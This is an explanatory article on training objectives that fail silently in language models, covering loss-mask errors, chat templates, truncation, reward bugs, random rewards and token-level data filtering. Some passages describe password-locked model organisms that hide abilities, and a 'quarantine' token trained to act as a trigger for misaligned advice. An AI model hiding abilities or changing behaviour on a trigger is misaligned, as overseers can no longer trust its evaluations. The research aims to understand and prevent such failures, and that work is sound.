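# Training objectives that fail silently because they mismatch the model's architecture

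## How a training signal reaches a language model's weights

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers. To train a model, developers write an objective, a formula whose value should improve as the model behaves better. They then run an optimiser, an algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that improves this value. Much of the work on making models safe uses the same method, with objectives such as a loss that favours refusing dangerous requests, a reward for honest answers, or a penalty on some unwanted pattern inside the network.

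A silent mismatch is a training objective or intervention that runs without error but acts on something other than what its designers assumed. The formula is right on paper, but the actual computation differs from it. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which stop a program, from silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs or gradients with no error message. Some silent mismatches are silent bugs. In others, the code does what its programmer meant, but the way the model passes information between words or layers still defeats the purpose.

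A badly chosen goal is a different problem because the formula itself is wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 model on human judgments of which of four samples was best. The instructions for judging summaries told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers in a hurry had settled on the shortcut of picking summaries that copied. The training did what the reward specified, so inspecting the code would not have revealed a fault.

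The same project also had a coding bug whose effects were obvious in the model's output. While reorganising the code, the team accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people liked least. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term that discourages the trained model from drifting away from a reference model. As a result, the model optimised for negative sentiment while still writing fluent English. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The program never crashed and the team was asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished, although reading a single sample would have revealed it. Ziegler and colleagues propose letting any labeler halt training, which would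 have worked here but would do little against a fault whose outputs look ordinary and whose loss curve can look ordinary for thousands of steps.

### From text to a loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that a fixed vocabulary maps to numbers. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Hugging Face, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2's vocabulary maps "usually, he would" to 23073, 11, 339 and 561. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The version of GPT-2 in the OpenAI work has 36 layers. Each has an attention step, which copies information from one token's stream into another's, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Before each step, a normalisation operation rescales the vector to a standard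 size. After the last layer, the model converts each token's vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Language models of this family are causal: each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An attention mask, the rule that says which tokens a given token can read from, enforces this. The restriction lets the model express the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token predictions:

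$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, $T$ is the length of the text, and $\theta$ is the full set of weights.

Training code has to match each output with the token it predicts, which is one position later. The output at position $t$ is computed from tokens 1 to $t$ and predicts token $t+1$. No output therefore predicts the first token, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that the shift leaves that position without a target. In a short example, the prompt has two tokens and the response has three, the last of which is the end-of-sequence token, which the model emits to stop writing. Two filler tokens, called padding, bring the text to the same length as others in its batch.

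| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | France | capital | Paris | . | end-of-sequence | padding | padding |
| Part | prompt | prompt | response | response | response | filler | filler |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position whose output predicts it | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A real conversation would also contain markers for each speaker, which a piece of code, the chat template, inserts. The example leaves them out.

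The loss mask is the list that says which tokens count towards the loss. With $m_t$ for its entry at position $t$ (1 if the token counts, 0 if not), the usual training loss is the masked cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\sum_{t=2}^{T}m_t}\sum_{t=2}^{T}m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Each term in this sum is close to zero when the model gives the correct token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the full stop 0.8 and the end-of-sequence token 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their average, the loss, is 0.34. The loss mask removes the terms for "France" and "capital" from the sum, but both tokens remain in the model's input and affect the loss through the prediction of "Paris".

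The outputs at positions 2, 3 and 4 predict the three response tokens, so the loss on those tokens acts on these outputs, even though position 2 belongs to the prompt. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert presents code that shifts the mask by one place together with the targets. Code that shifted only one of them would still run.

### From the loss to the weights

Backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It starts at the loss and works backwards through every operation that contributed to it, applying the chain rule of calculus. The resulting numbers, one for each weight, form the gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$. In its simplest form, the optimiser then updates the weights by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

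The gradient flows backward along the paths of the forward computation. The model predicts token 5 from the output at position 4, which draws on positions 1 to 3 through attention, so the loss on that token sends a gradient into the computation at all four positions. The model uses the same weights at every position, so the optimiser has no separate set to adjust for a token such as "Paris". An update based on one token's loss changes how the model computes every token.

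Developers use this training process in two main ways after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict all kinds of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply an example response and minimise the loss above, with the prompt masked out. In an example from the online textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers the question. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss function but different data and masks.

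In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the response. The model writes one, a grader (a program or another model) scores it, and the update makes the tokens of good responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the rule from the aim of maximising expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. Here $\tau$ is one complete sampled response, $p_\theta$ is the distribution of responses the model produces with its current weights, $R(\tau)$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over samples. The difficulty is that the weights affect which responses turn up in the first place. The identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ gets round it, by turning the gradient of the average into an average that a program can estimate from samples:

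$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Raw rewards are also noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, the reward they would expect anyway, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. Both steps together give the basic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

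The action $a_t$ is the token the model chose at position $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than expected. Lambert's *Lecture 3* describes the product as combining which action was taken with how good it was. In the example, the sum runs over tokens 3, 4 and 5. If the grader gives this response a reward of 1 and other responses to the same prompt average 0.4, the simplest methods assign all three tokens an advantage of 0.6. More complex methods compute a separate advantage for each token.

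Apart from a scaling factor, supervised fine-tuning is the special case of policy-gradient training in which every advantage equals one and the tokens come from the training data. Both methods therefore depend on each token having a weight at the right position.

Reinforcement learning often adds the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues optimised

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

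where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score from a model of human preferences, $\rho$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the trained model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Their labelers judged only style, so this term had the job of keeping the text coherent and on topic, and even with the reward reversed the output stayed fluent.

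### Why the curves look normal

The optimiser lowers whatever loss the code computes. Suppose a faulty mask drops token 5, the end-of-sequence token, from the example's loss. It starts at 0.46, the average over the two remaining tokens, and falls to 0.05 as training raises the probability of each to 0.95. The curve is smooth and the model does get better at predicting those two tokens, but it gets no training signal for predicting the end-of-sequence token.

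Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, found that the mask in training software for the model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. Plumbline is a system that Amazon uses to check training software against trusted references. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed a check for stable training from start to finish. The models were newly released and the software had only just begun to support them, which is when faults are most likely, so the count is a poor guide to mature set-ups. Still, the results show that a falling loss rules out little, because it shows only that the model is fitting the tokens the loss covers, not whether those are the right tokens.

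In one extreme case, a framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with a set of internal matrices transposed. Shape checks missed the error because the matrices were square. The loss started at 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correctly loaded model and about 12.2 for random guessing over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. An engineer who knew the correct starting value would have caught the error at step one, but the loss still fell during training, so the downward curve didn't reveal it. In another case, the training code stored weights at such low precision that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step kept their old value, yet the loss looked normal.

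Of the 61 problems, 28 arose in model-specific parts that the description of GPT-2 above does not include. The models Wen and colleagues tested use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens; linear attention, which replaces the lookup with a running summary; and hyper-connections, which widen the single residual stream into several. The 28 also include problems with new low-precision weight formats.

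Faults in the training signal are also harder to notice because a pretrained model writes plausible text before fine-tuning begins. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A team watching that score would have had little reason to suspect that the rewards were random.

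Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model's scores. Clipping, which limits the size of each update, may amplify habits the model already has. The other possible cause is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in earlier training. Given 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the test, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports contamination, as random rewards helped Qwen in its experiments but did little for Llama or harmed it. But contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also saw them on freshly generated problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They also replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. In the best of 32 runs, a partly trained OLMo-2 model improved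 from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction it never got above 23%.

The best runs overstate the effect. In another experiment, two versions of the model trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Everything else was the same, so the difference must still come from the models. A rising score can reflect ability the model already had, and a flat score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since Mao and colleagues found that very early versions barely improved even with correct rewards.

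A broken reward sometimes makes the model visibly worse. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can help on a narrow set of prompts if the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, but degrade the model over a broad set. A broken reward therefore seems more likely to go unnoticed when a team trains a model on a single skill and measures only that skill.

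### Three ways to lose the signal

As a training signal passes from the objective's formula to the model's weights, it can be applied in the wrong place, affect more than its intended target, or be cancelled by the architecture.

Training signals are usually misplaced because of indexing errors. Lambert lists several common ones among bugs where training runs but the model learns the wrong thing: including prompt tokens in the loss, computing losses on padding, and assigning the reward to the last slot of the array rather than the last token the model generated. In the example sequence, that last error puts the reward on position 7, a padding token, instead of position 5.

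A training signal can spread to other tokens even when the code is correct. Suppose token 3 is a step of reasoning and token 4 is the answer, and the designers reward only the answer, hoping to leave the reasoning unchanged. The same weights produce both tokens, so the update for token 4 also changes how the model writes token 3. Feedback spillover is the name for this effect when a reward on a model's output also changes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

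Cancellation happens when a later operation removes the quantity the objective measures. For example, designers might add a penalty proportional to $\lVert h\rVert^2$, the squared length of some internal vector $h$, to suppress whatever $h$ represents. If the next operation divides $h$ by its length, only the direction of $h$ is passed on. Training can then shrink $h$ tenfold and cut the penalty to a hundredth of its value without changing the result of any later computation.

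## Loss masks that select the wrong tokens

In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually want a model to learn the assistant's replies and not the user's questions, so the loss mask has to exclude the questions in every training conversation. Sam Marks, who supervises alignment research projects, wrote on the forum LessWrong that by far the most common mistake in such work is to omit the mask and train on whole transcripts. Marks reports seeing this in almost every project.

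### From a conversation to labels

A conversation starts as a list of messages, each with the role of system (the developer's standing instructions), user or assistant. The chat template joins them into one string. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* reproduces the template for Qwen2, one of Alibaba's open models. That template writes each message as an opening marker, the role name, the text and a closing marker. A tokeniser then converts the string into token numbers.

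The training code copies the token numbers to use as labels, the correct answers for the model's predictions. Wherever a token should not count towards the loss, the code overwrites its label with −100, and the loss function skips that position. Real token numbers are never negative, so −100 cannot be mistaken for one. The code then applies the one-place shift. The model's input still contains the whole conversation.

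For the France example, the correct labels and two faulty versions look like this, with words in place of token numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | France | capital | Paris | . | end-of-sequence | padding | padding |
| Correct labels | −100 | −100 | Paris | . | end-of-sequence | −100 | −100 |
| Prompt left in | France | capital | Paris | . | end-of-sequence | −100 | −100 |
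| Stop token lost | −100 | −100 | Paris | . | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Leaving the prompt in the loss adds a term for "capital" but not for "France", the first token. "Capital" is hard to guess from "France" alone, so suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Its term is then 4.61, while the three response tokens together contribute 1.02. The average loss rises from 0.34 to 1.41, and more than four-fifths of it comes from a word the user wrote. Long prompts also reduce the response's weight in the average. With 900 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, the response gets a tenth of the weight.

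A loss mask for chat data also has to handle the markers around each message. When a chat model is in use, the surrounding software writes the opening marker and the role name, and the model writes the rest. Hugging Face's training template for the LFM2 models therefore leaves the opening marker and role name out of the loss but counts the closing marker, because the model has to learn to produce it and stop.

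### Where the boundary comes from

TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, has two ways of locating the reply, both described in its *SFT Trainer* guide (TRL 1.12.0, as of September 2026). If developers store each example as a separate prompt and completion, TRL masks the prompt by default. If they store whole conversations, they have to turn on assistant-only loss and use a chat template with a pair of generation markers around the assistant's text. These markers are part of the template's code and do not appear in the string it produces.

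Without that setting, TRL computes the loss on the entire conversation. It raises no error, since some developers want this. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, recommends keeping the loss on the prompt when the model will also have to generate that text, as in pretraining.

A user ran into the default in the Hugging Face forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*. The user expected the software to mask the question, but the printed labels for one conversation contained 61 token numbers and no −100. Judging by the speaker markers, 34 of the 61 came before the assistant's reply. An AI model had first recommended a TRL class that no longer exists, then a general-purpose batching class from another Hugging Face library. The second class masks padding but doesn't distinguish between speakers.

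Data split into prompts and completions can also lose that split when TRL applies an optional function that formats each example before tokenisation. According to Hugging Face, applying such a function converts the data to plain language-modelling text, for which TRL computes the loss on every token by default. The training logs would not show the change, because TRL calculates the reported loss and accuracy only over the tokens that the mask includes.

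### Templates without generation markers

Most chat templates ship without generation markers, since a model can run without them. In *Add assistant mask support to Qwen3-8B*, a contributor proposed adding them to one widely used model. If developers turn on assistant-only loss with an unmarked template, the mask selects no tokens. TRL now stops with an error when an example has no assistant tokens. It also recognises about twenty model families, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS, and swaps in a corrected template for most of them. For any other model, developers have to edit the template themselves.

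A careless edit can also label the whole conversation as assistant text. This happens when a template prints every speaker's message with the same line of code and the edit puts generation markers around that line. The check for missing assistant tokens would still pass because the mask would not be empty. To avoid this, Hugging Face's corrected templates for Gemma 3 and LFM2 first split the line into a separate branch for each role.

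Other training code searches the finished text for the reply. An older version of TRL looked for a fixed phrase such as "### Assistant:". Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warned that some tokenisers, such as Llama 2's, split the same phrase into different tokens depending on the surrounding text, so a search for the expected tokens could miss it. Another tool searched from the start of the conversation for the assistant's words, and could match an earlier place where the user had written them. It also counted a token only if the whole token lay inside the matched text. Its faulty masking set every label to −100 and the loss became NaN ("not a number"), which is easy to notice.

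### Replies lost to truncation

By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example. If the prompt alone is longer than that, truncation removes the whole reply and every remaining label is −100, which the loss ignores. The example then adds nothing to the loss, and training continues as long as other examples in the batch have unmasked tokens. If none do, the average loss is zero divided by zero, which is NaN.

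TRL's error for missing assistant tokens can also appear when truncation has removed all of them. Hugging Face describes no equivalent check for prompt-and-completion data. Partial truncation is harder to notice in either format. It always removes the end of the reply, including its closing token, so a dataset full of long replies gives the model few examples of how to end one.

Keeping the end of each example instead caused a different problem in TRL 0.16.0. In *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, the user jdebaer traced a NaN to the code for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The code kept the last 1,024 positions of each padded row. When a very short answer was in a batch with long ones, those positions could all be padding, so the loss mask was all zeros. Keeping the end is now a deprecated option in TRL's supervised trainer.

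### Models that also read images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, often use separate training code. In *MedGemma finetuning*, a developer asked why an example notebook for Google's medical model trained on the prompt as well as the answer. The reply was that the notebook followed TRL's default. Since version 0.22.0, TRL has also supported completion-only training for these models.

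A bug in another open-source framework caused whole-sequence training. The framework's code for multimodal models rebuilt the labels from the raw messages, discarding the masks computed in an earlier step. It then called a function that should have masked the messages not meant for training but returned the labels unchanged. Only Gemma 3n had a working version of the function, so every other multimodal model that used this code trained on user messages.

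TRL's developers blocked the risky combination of assistant-only loss and vision-language models. *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* quotes the error a developer got in May 2026 when trying to train Qwen3.5-4B-Base on text alone. TRL had classed the model as a vision-language model, and passing the text tokeniser directly to the trainer removed the error. TRL's corrected templates now cover several vision-language families, so the restriction may no longer apply.

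### Reasoning that the template deletes

Qwen3 models can write a chain of thought between thinking tags. Their chat template keeps this reasoning in assistant messages that follow the user's latest question and strips it from earlier ones. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* presents this as a way to keep the context relevant during inference.

In training, the same rule discards data. Suppose a developer trains a model on a conversation with five questions and a chain of thought before each answer. The rule removes the first four chains of thought before tokenisation, so no mask can include them. If the loss still counts the first four answers, it trains the model to answer those questions without reasoning first.

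A later message can change how the template formats an earlier one. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the user asks for 2 × 3 and the assistant calls a multiplication tool. The template includes an empty pair of thinking tags in the assistant's message, but omits them once the developer appends the tool's result. Code that finds the new tokens by comparing the text before and after the addition would then misidentify them. TRL has a function that tests whether a template changes earlier messages in this way.

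TRL's corrected Qwen3 template always keeps the reasoning, but in supervised fine-tuning, TRL uses it only for assistant-only loss. Otherwise, the original template deletes reasoning without raising an error. The correction can also create a mismatch between training and deployment, because if developers deploy the model with the original template, its conversations will lack the earlier reasoning that was included in training.

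### Models that never learn to stop

Some tokenisers have no padding token, so developers reuse the end-of-sequence token as filler. TRL does this automatically when no padding token is set. If the code then finds padding by its token number, it masks the real stop token along with the filler. In the France example, positions 5, 6 and 7 would all hold the same number and be masked, which gives the last row of the table. Code can avoid this by recording which positions it added as filler.

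The problem barely shows in the loss curve but is visible in the model's output. One developer fine-tuned a model on French text and found that it always kept writing until it hit the length limit. The developer had used the same token for padding and end-of-sequence, and suspected that the loss mask had treated the end-of-sequence token as padding. Hugging Face used to warn TRL users to keep the two tokens different for this reason. The guide to TRL version 1.12.0 describes masking padding by position but lists no error for a shared token, so developers who supply their own batching code can still make the mistake.

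The stop token can be wrong even when the mask is correct. Some pretrained Qwen models have a chat template that ends each turn with a marker different from the tokeniser's end-of-sequence token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells developers to set the end-of-sequence token to the template's closing marker so that replies end correctly.

### When training on the prompt helps

Counting prompt tokens in the loss can be a sensible choice. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set the prompt's weight, which defaulted to 0.01 against 1 for the response. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets at ten prompt weights from 0 (full masking) to 1 (no masking), then scored the 60 resulting models on 13 benchmarks.

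Responses averaged about three times the length of prompts in one dataset and eight times in another. Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the third dataset by reversing examples, so that the model had to produce the question from the answer. Responses in that dataset averaged 8% of the prompt's length.

The prompt weight had no significant effect on the two datasets with long responses. On the short-response data, combined performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, with an estimated best value of 0.24. Full masking almost always gave the worst result on the seven benchmarks that showed a clear trend. The gains were around 20 percentage points on two tests of long-form writing, where weights near 1 worked best, but under 2 points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Six translation benchmarks showed no clear pattern.

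In these experiments the loss fluctuated more at small non-zero prompt weights than with full masking, although OpenAI had described the small prompt weight as a way to stabilise training. Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit to less overfitting. At prompt weights up to about 0.1, models reproduced most of the training responses from memory. At higher weights they reproduced fewer and tended to write longer responses. Small non-zero weights also kept the model closer to its pretrained state. Four standard remedies for overfitting did not match the effect. On Llama 2, the best of them scored 0.84 on the combined measure, against 0.89 for a fractional prompt weight.

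The pattern reappeared on two more datasets shortened in the same way, with Llama 3 8B added to the models. But each setting was run with only one random seed, and the short-response data were largely artificial. Another language model judged the long-form writing, and such judges can favour longer answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko argue that length alone does not explain the gain, because scores rose almost steadily with the prompt weight while length did not.

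*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) also cites Shi and colleagues' finding that computing loss on the instructions can help when fine-tuning data are limited. When responses are short or examples are few, the model has few response tokens to learn from, so it makes sense that including the prompt in the loss would help. The evidence gives little reason to expect a gain when there are many long responses.

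### Models that learn to predict the user

Alignment research often aims to instil one behaviour and study its effects, so a loss mask can be wrong for that purpose even if it raises benchmark scores. A commenter on Marks's post objected that training on a related side task often improves a model. Marks replied that the warning was mainly about research, and that it would be mildly surprising if odd effects were common in ordinary commercial use.

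Another participant had trained model organisms, which are models given a deliberate flaw or quirk for researchers to study. Some were password-locked, meaning they hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Masking everything except the assistant's text made it easier to teach the intended behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities. The participant thought this mattered most with long system prompts. Many transcripts repeat the same system prompt, so an unmasked loss rewards the model for memorising it. The participant usually trained only a small set of added weights, and suggested that irrelevant tokens might use up their limited capacity.

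A commenter in the thread also tells a story about a friend who trained a customer-service model in 2021 without masking the users' messages. While the friend was demonstrating it to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said this to the model.

In another case from the thread, a participant found the fault by accident while studying an interpretability tool, a method for examining what a model represents internally. The tool indicated that a model made strangely strong predictions about how the human would behave, even before the human had said anything. This led the participant to discover that someone had trained the model on the user's turns as well as the assistant's.

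The account includes no model name or measurements. When the mask leaves in the first word of a user's message, that word becomes a prediction target, so training rewards the model for predicting the message from the preceding text. A correct mask removes that direct reward. The participant pointed out that sampling the human's turns from the model would also have revealed the fault, though people rarely do this with an assistant.

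## What masking does and does not block in a causal model

Developers also use "masking" for two operations other than the loss mask, and code that uses the wrong kind of mask still runs. An attention mask hides some tokens from others, which a loss mask never does. A gradient mask doesn't change the predictions or the loss, but it stops part of the resulting update from reaching some of the weights.

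### Three operations on five tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model on the five tokens of the France example, without the padding, and every token after the first counts towards the loss, as in pretraining. The developer wants to "mask" token 3, "Paris". The effects below occur within a single training step, before the optimiser changes the weights.

With a loss mask on token 3, all the predictions stay the same and one loss term disappears:

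| Token predicted | Output that predicts it | Prediction | Gradient from this token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, capital | 1 | same | same, through position 1 |
| 3, Paris | 2 | same | none |
| 4, full stop | 3 | same | same, through positions 1 to 3 |
| 5, end-of-sequence | 4 | same | same, through positions 1 to 4 |

With an attention mask that stops position 4 from reading position 3 at any layer, one prediction changes:

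| Token predicted | Output that predicts it | Prediction | Gradient from this token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, capital | 1 | same | same |
| 3, Paris | 2 | same | same |
| 4, full stop | 3 | same | same |
| 5, end-of-sequence | 4 | different | through positions 1, 2 and 4 only |

With a gradient mask that lets the loss on token 3 update only a reserved group of weights, the predictions and the loss stay the same:

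| Token predicted | Output that predicts it | Prediction | Gradient from this token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, capital | 1 | same | updates all weights |
| 3, Paris | 2 | same | updates the reserved weights only |
| 4, full stop | 3 | same | updates all weights |
| 5, end-of-sequence | 4 | same | updates all weights |

The attention mask leaves the loss on "Paris" in place, so the model still learns to write the word. The loss mask removes that loss, but the model still learns from "Paris" as context.

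### Hiding a token that comes later

In an attention step, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can read. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the weights of one attention head, one of several attention units that run side by side in a layer, as

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right),\qquad M_{rc}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } c>r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

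Here $QK^\top$ holds a relevance score for every pair of positions, $d$ is the dimension of the head's vectors, and $M$ is the attention mask. The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to one, and a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero. Position $r$ therefore gets nothing from any position $c$ that comes after it.

This holds through the whole model. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ depends only on token $t$. Each layer computes the new vector at $t$ from the old vectors at positions 1 to $t$, so if those depend only on tokens up to $t$, the new one does too. Later tokens therefore don't affect the output at position $t$, and the gradient of that output with respect to any of them is zero.

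Hiding a later token from an earlier one does nothing in a causal model. For example, designers might block reasoning tokens from attending to the answer that follows, so that the answer doesn't influence the chain of thought. But the causal mask already sets all of those entries to $-\infty$. A reward on the answer can still change the reasoning through feedback spillover, which no attention mask prevents. A dependency test would immediately show that the added mask has no effect.

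Geva and colleagues define their method for blocking attention as stopping position $r$ from attending to position $c$, where $r\le c$. Read literally, this covers only attention to later tokens, which the causal mask already blocks, and each token's attention to itself. In their experiments, blocking the last token from attending to earlier ones had large effects, so the reversed inequality is almost certainly just a notation error. But code that implemented the condition as printed would run without errors and leave attention between different tokens unchanged.

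### What a loss mask leaves in place

When the loss on "Paris" is masked, the losses on tokens 4 and 5 still send gradients through position 3. Training therefore shapes how the model represents "Paris" to better predict the text that follows.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this on purpose. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on answers to questions about invented authors, and masked the loss on the authors' names. They compared masking with ordinary training and with an unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving the names a high probability.

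| Training | Answers that contain an invented author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss on every token | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Loss mask on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model repeated names from the questions. The model with the loss mask mostly used "he" or "she" instead, yet it got about three-quarters as many answers right as the model with the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues trained on the answers without the questions, so the masked names were the main link between a fact and its author, and the model must have learned from them. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked only 15 of its grades by hand, but grading errors can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 3.5% and 20.8%.

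They found something similar with abusive language. They mixed 212 million tokens of Reddit text, from documents that had failed a toxicity filter, into 4 billion tokens of further training. A probe could then distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones better in the loss-masked model than in a model trained normally on the same text. In a smaller experiment with growing amounts of toxic text, the loss-masked models became more likely to write toxic text, though much less so than the normally trained ones.

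This suits a developer who wants a model to recognise abuse, but it is a silent mismatch for one who masks the loss on passages about pathogens, hoping to keep the model ignorant of them.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured the difference between masking and real removal. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of language models while preserving biology. A classifier labelled every token of the pretraining text as medical or not. One group of models trained with a loss mask on the medical tokens. For a second group, the code also replaced each medical token with a special hidden marker, so the models never saw the original word. A third group trained without the documents that a classifier judged to be medical. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

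With removal, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Prediction loss makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because the mask acts directly on that loss, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on multiple-choice exams. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect in other subjects.

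The two token-level methods, loss masking and removal, diverged when Rathi and Radford tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered model. They compared both with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal vectors for an unwanted topic. The loss-masked model needed 3 times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover, and the model with removal needed 13 times as many, so removal took about four times as many tokens to undo as loss masking. This result fits Rathi and Radford's earlier warning that a loss-masked model might build useful representations of the masked words from context.

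Removal and loss masking also gave different results when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions while answering others. Models trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, while loss-masked models refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easier to learn when the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Loss masking would blur that distinction, because the model has read the medical words throughout training.

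Removing tokens leaves gaps in the context of the tokens the developer wants to keep. How well removal works also depends on the classifier's accuracy. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### Masked tokens that become triggers

A token that never carries loss can control a behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They first trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave badly when this token is present and well when it is absent. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial, medical or sports advice. The quarantine token appeared once in each conversation, in the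 system prompt, and the loss covered only the assistant's replies.

Without the token in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21. A control model with the same system prompts, but without the special documents or a single token for the quarantine label, did so at a rate of 0.49. On broader tests of misaligned behaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. When O'Brien and colleagues put the token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose to roughly the control model's level, and it rose to a similar level in models whose earlier documents had covered safe topics. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the link between the token and the bad advice came from the fine-tuning, when no loss was computed on the token.

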